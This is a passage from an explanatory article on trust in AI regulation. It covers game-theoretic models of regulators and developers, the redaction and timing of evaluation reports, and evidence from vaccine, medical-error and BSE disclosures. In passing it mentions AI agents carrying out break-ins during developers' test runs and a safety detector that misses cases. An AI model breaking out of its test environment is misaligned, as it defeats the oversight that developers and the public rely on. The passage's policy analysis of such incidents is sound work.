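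Careful users can't make regulation work if enforcement costs too much. Alalawi and colleagues also tried an enforcement cost of 5, more than the regulator's funding of 4. Regulators then had little reason to enforce the rules, and careful users avoided AI systems even where an unregulated one would, on balance, have benefited them.

The government could instead reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In the simulations, this helped only when the system wasn't too risky for users, and it could produce a cycle. Regulators enforced the rules while there were offenders to catch, and developers became safer. With fewer offenders to catch, regulators earned fewer rewards, so they enforced the rules less and unsafe developers returned. With one set of values, enforcement was worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers were unsafe.

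### How much the game leaves out

The model assumes that users know a regulator's record before they choose, and that they can learn it without effort or expense. Today most users couldn't name the authority that supervises their chatbot, let alone judge its work. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models a similar game in which trusting a company means checking on it less often. It concludes that unless monitoring becomes easier, companies can shift growing risks onto their users.

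Use of AI is also a doubtful measure of trust in it. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 US adults in March 2026, 51% said they used AI to research topics, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). People may use a system they distrust because it is convenient or because their employer requires it. A developer could therefore lose the public's trust without losing many customers.

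The regulator's funding may not depend on use either. The AI Office wouldn't automatically lose its budget if Europeans stopped using chatbots, so their distrust could affect that budget only through politics. The assumption fits private auditors better, since an auditor with a bad reputation may lose clients, though those clients are developers rather than users.

Many victims of the summer's break-ins weren't users. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have protected itself by refusing to use OpenAI's agents. Alalawi and colleagues' model also leaves out competition between developers and doesn't let users choose between AI systems. They acknowledge both of these gaps and call for real-world tests of their predictions.

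*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) replaces the equations with AI language models that play the same game. This tended to produce less trust and more rule-breaking than the equations did, and making users' trust conditional sometimes made the results worse. How a language model plays a described game is poor evidence of how people would behave, but the result suggests that the benefits of conditional trust depend on how the players make decisions.

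### What people can learn from what gets published

Users can reward good regulation only if they can find out about it. If an outside assessor discovers that the coding agent's detector misses half the cases, what the public learns depends on where the report goes.

If the report goes only to the regulator, people have to judge the developer by what the regulator does next. An order to fix the detector would suggest that it was faulty, but silence could mean that the detector works, that officials are still reading the report or that they have decided to do nothing. People would have to trust the regulator instead of the developer, and most Californians in TechEquity's survey didn't trust either level of government.

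If the developer can black out parts of the report before publication, readers have to guess what is missing. Suppose 20 out of 100 assessments find a serious fault. Developers black out something in 18 of those 20 reports, and in 24 of the other 80 for genuine security reasons. There is then a 43% chance (18 out of 42) that a report with a blacked-out passage found a serious fault, so readers will also suspect the 24 developers who were only protecting security.

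Those developers would benefit if the assessor could say whether the missing material affects the conclusions. OpenAI's terms for Apollo allow this, although they also let the company remove evidence behind a finding. A regulator could go further by reading the full report and publicly confirming that each removal was justified.

Publishing evaluations in full lets outsiders check the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Caroline Siegel-Singh, the think-tank researcher, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work, which would encourage more thorough reviews. Most users will never read a technical report, but Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators can tell them which regulators do their job well. They also suggest that evaluators register their planned tests in advance. Readers could then notice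 if a test's results were missing.

Publishing everything at once would sometimes be dangerous, because a report on a weak detector could show criminals how to avoid it. In software security, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI assessor could partly solve the problem by publishing its main conclusion immediately and the technical evidence after a similar delay.

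Even a full report can mislead people who forget the limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research stresses these limits in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Similarly, O'Neill thought transparency could add to people's confusion if they had no way to assess the information.

Restaurant inspections offer some evidence of how publishing a simple result affects behaviour and safety. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grade in the window. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and customers became more responsive to hygiene. They also linked the grades to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. But Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and attributed the fall to the course of a salmonella outbreak that had begun before the county introduced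 the grades. Customers and restaurants may well have responded to the published grades, but the benefit to health is unproven.

### Do companies lose more trust by admitting failures or hiding them?

A developer has good reason to fear that disclosing incidents will damage its reputation. Anthropic searched its own test runs and disclosed three break-ins. A rival that never searched would have had nothing to disclose, and some customers might have concluded that its models were safer. Frequent reports of minor faults could also scare people away from a product that is safer than the alternatives. Requiring all developers to monitor their models would reduce the disadvantage to those that search, especially if each also had to publish the number of incidents and the number of runs it had checked.

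The best experimental evidence on this question comes from research on vaccines. Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openly describing its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and didn't make people more willing to take the vaccine.

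For AI, this suggests that admitting a fault may reduce use of the model while improving the reputation of whoever admits it. A regulator would probably welcome that trade-off, but a developer that earns money from the model's use might not. The comparison is imperfect because the health authorities weren't selling the vaccine and hadn't caused its drawbacks.

Medical errors are closer in that respect, since the person who admits the mistake also made it. Mazor and colleagues (2004) gave 958 members of an American health plan descriptions of a doctor's error followed by different responses. When the doctor fully disclosed the mistake, people trusted the doctor more and were less likely to say they would change doctors.

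The University of Michigan's hospitals tried such a policy, telling patients about errors and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state.

Hiding a fault can still be better for a company than admitting it. Suppose an admission would lower public trust in a developer by 5 points, while exposure by someone else would lower it by 20. The developer then loses less trust on average by hiding the fault if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Security researchers and other victims revealed some of the 2026 incidents, but the Australian government didn't hear about the Medicare files for 84 days. If developers decide what to publish, their openness will depend partly on how likely outsiders are to find out anyway.

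Regulators can lose trust through concealment too. The FAA's reputation suffered after it emerged how much it hadn't known about the 737 MAX. Britain's experience with BSE, or "mad cow disease", shows that officials can lose trust without lying. For years ministers assured the public that beef was safe, but in 1996 they announced that the disease had probably spread to people. The official inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, concluded in 2000 that the government hadn't lied but had been preoccupied with avoiding an alarmist reaction. It found that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and that the public felt betrayed.

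The same ministry had been responsible for supporting farmers and protecting the people who ate their products. In 2000 the government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which publishes its advice and holds its board meetings in public. An AI authority that also promotes its country's AI industry could face a similar conflict, and people would have reason to doubt its reassurances even when they were true.
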